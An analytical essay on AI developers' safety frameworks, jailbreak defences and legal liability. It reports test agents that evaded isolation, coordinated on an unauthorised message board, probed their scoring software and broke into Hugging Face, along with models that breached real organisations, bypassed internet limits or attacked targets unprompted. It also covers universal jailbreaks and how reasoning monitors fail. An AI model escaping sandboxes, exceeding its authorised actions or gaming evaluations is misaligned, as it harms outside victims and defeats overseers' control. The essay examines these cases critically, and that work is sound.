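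Competition weakens the promises further. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if people can already use an equally capable one with fewer protections.

This resembles a developer's argument in court that the attacker would have used another tool. The reasoning may be correct for any one release. But if five companies all use it, each can say that its own model makes little difference, while the hospital faces attackers who can choose among five models. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with competitors plays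 a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

Breaking one of these promises would not necessarily break the law. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate document, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework for the Californian and European rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

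Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company first had to put the required safeguards in place, regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to follow but says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

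Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but this obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match.

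"Highly capable" here means that a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help someone create a new biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company would be without a policy. It now also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

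Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible as a view about what is best for the world, but less persuasive as an answer to someone its model has injured. In *The T.J. Hooper*, tug owners could not excuse their lack of radios by showing that other owners did without them. A developer that released a model without adequate safeguards would have similar trouble defending itself by pointing to what its competitors did.

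Even the old promise worked only if the company could tell when a model had passed a threshold. A developer that underestimates its model can keep a strict promise and still release something dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In February 2026, shortly before the change, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed the threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

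### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

OpenAI became the first of these companies to apply its highest hacking threshold, called Critical, to a finished model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

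On 18 August, OpenAI described further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the evidence about Astra and the recent break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents as its reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened permissions and network access in its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

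OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that other safeguards included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. In Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese warned that the extra security might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate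 work".

OpenAI followed its framework in several respects. It acted before it was certain, strengthened its controls during development and gave different users access to different abilities. But it released the model less than four weeks after first saying that the model might be at the Critical level, and it decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. That may have been sensible, since nobody had applied the Critical standard before, but a framework does little to constrain a company that can change it while applying it.

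If an Astra customer attacked a hospital, OpenAI would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable. The patients might reply that millions of people did not need access so soon.

### Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it added the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

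The threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-2, has been harder to apply. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams that included experts. Anthropic changed the wording on 26 May 2026 and described the change as a clarification. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the rare experts whose shortage is the main obstacle to creating new catastrophic weapons. For example, a well-funded team could use the model to complete the whole project instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

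Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not passed CB-2. The two statements are consistent under the new wording, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The earlier wording would have made it harder to say that the model fell short.

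Anthropic may have had good scientific reasons for the change, but it shows how much depends on who defines the threshold. A court would not be bound by Anthropic's definition, and the victims of an attack could use the finding of significant uplift itself as proof that the company knew of a danger.

Passing the threshold would also have led to only limited changes under Anthropic's own plan, which is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says this would probably require security close to the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, which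 is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states.

### How safeguards have performed against misuse

Developers of hosted models usually rely on several safeguards at once. In the design Anthropic published in 2024, the company first decides how much access a customer should have. Software called a classifier then checks the customer's requests and the model's answers as they appear. Slower, more thorough checks follow, and staff look for new jailbreaks and update the classifiers to block them.

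The later stages matter because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the classifiers miss 1 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 percent, although the attacker may open another account. A developer that has released the model's weights cannot suspend people who run the model on their own.

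Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In automated tests with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but required 23.7 percent more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system designed to withhold information about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels. One found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests.

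The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in one released six months later.

The need for seven hours of expert work would stop many people who might misuse a model on impulse, but not a determined group. These results also apply more to weapons than to hacking, where it is harder to tell attackers from defenders.

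Criminals and spies have used hosted models in attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used the company's programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand money, in some cases more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built new detection tools and shared information with the authorities.

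In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

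In both cases monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. The evidence comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little about the espionage campaign for others to check the account. It is also hard to tell how common such attacks are, because companies that monitor their customers more closely will find more misuse, and nobody can count the attacks that refusals prevented.

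The difference between ten minutes and seven hours is probably the most useful finding for a negligence case. It suggests that developers can make a model much harder to misuse, though none has made misuse impossible. A court could reasonably expect a developer to match the stronger safeguard once others had shown it was practical. The safeguards' failures matter more for strict liability, because they are evidence that reasonable care does not remove the risk.

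### Models that attacked without a user asking

The clearest example of autonomous misbehaviour began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

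The more agents a developer runs, the more likely it is that at least one will escape. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of getting out, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape would be about 70 percent. The real chances are not independent, because an agent that finds a way out may tell the others. Testing agents separately may therefore make a developer too confident about what a large group will do.

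The agents were running an unreleased model, so no restriction on customers would have helped. OpenAI responded by pausing much of its model development for two weeks, and later rebuilt its research systems. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it says that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. (A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.)

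Anthropic has had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The company had set up the tests incorrectly. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

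A court might see the Anthropic breaches as the simpler cases. If a developer mistakenly gives a model capable of hacking a way to reach real computers, the victim can point to a specific error that better checks would probably have caught. This is like a tiger's keeper leaving the gate open. It is harder to say what a careful developer should have done if a group of agents gets past a barrier that competent engineers thought would hold. OpenAI would still need to explain its delay in recognising its own agents, though.

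OpenAI's tighter restrictions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced them, an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer in which OpenAI agents probed US government websites.

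The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a version of Astra before release, in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack on out-of-bounds targets without being asked to, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, so the results do not show how often the released product would do this. But they suggest that Astra, the more capable model, needed stronger outside restraints than the earlier one.

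OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Separate systems monitor every internal deployment that uses tools. These measures address what went wrong in July, but the public evidence that they work comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The monitoring works best when a model writes out its reasoning, because software can then detect a stated intention to cheat. OpenAI acknowledges that models that leave out this reasoning are harder to monitor, and it is studying what causes the difference. If a developer changed its training and this hid the model's reasoning, it would remove one of its own safeguards, perhaps unintentionally.

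### When a developer cannot reliably contain a danger

If no safeguard is reliable, a developer can release the model and accept the remaining risk, limit access to certain people, or withhold the model. The companies have done all three.

Google DeepMind is unusually open about accepting a risk. It recognises that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at aiding cyberattacks, but it recommends a level of security designed mainly to stop insiders and non-state attackers. It argues that defenders could adapt if someone stole the model, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Anthropic made a similar choice on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It thought people were more likely to misuse the model through a universal jailbreak than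 by stealing the weights.

Developers can't avoid decisions like these, because the only way to have perfect security is to have no model. Negligence law allows such decisions if the developer weighed the risk reasonably, but most of the risk the developer accepts falls on strangers.

Narrower access can be better when nobody is sure how well the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model to everyone would bring the public $500 million in benefits a year and cause $300 million in expected harm, while giving it only to vetted defenders would bring $200 million in benefits and cause $10 million in expected harm. General release looks slightly better, with a net benefit of $200 million rather than $190 million. But if both harms are actually twice as large as the developer estimated, general release causes a net loss of $100 million, while limited access still has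 a net benefit of $180 million.

Astra's release combined the two approaches by giving the public a restricted version and a few testers stronger abilities. This protects hospitals only if the restrictions on the public version hold. The ability is still in the model, so someone who defeated those restrictions might reach at least part of it. A separate model that had never learned the most dangerous skills would be safer, but might be worse at ordinary programming.

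OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI said it was still holding the model back until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

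OpenAI released a model with a Critical hacking ability but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably respect its limits. The company seems to think its safeguards can manage a dangerous ability more easily than a tendency to exceed instructions. In terms of the old animal cases, Astra is more like a dog that its owner has seen snapping at people. A cautious owner would keep such a dog away from the public, and OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra also answers Weil's doubt that developers have enough reason to hold a model back. However, one decision made under intense public scrutiny is weak evidence of what companies will do when a competitor is ahead and the public is paying less attention.

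Withholding a model protects people from what customers might do with it, but not from the developer's own tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running a model that OpenAI had not released. To remove that risk too, a company would have to stop the model from using tools, even internally, as OpenAI said it would do for its most capable models in September. But the company would then be much less able to test whether better safeguards work.
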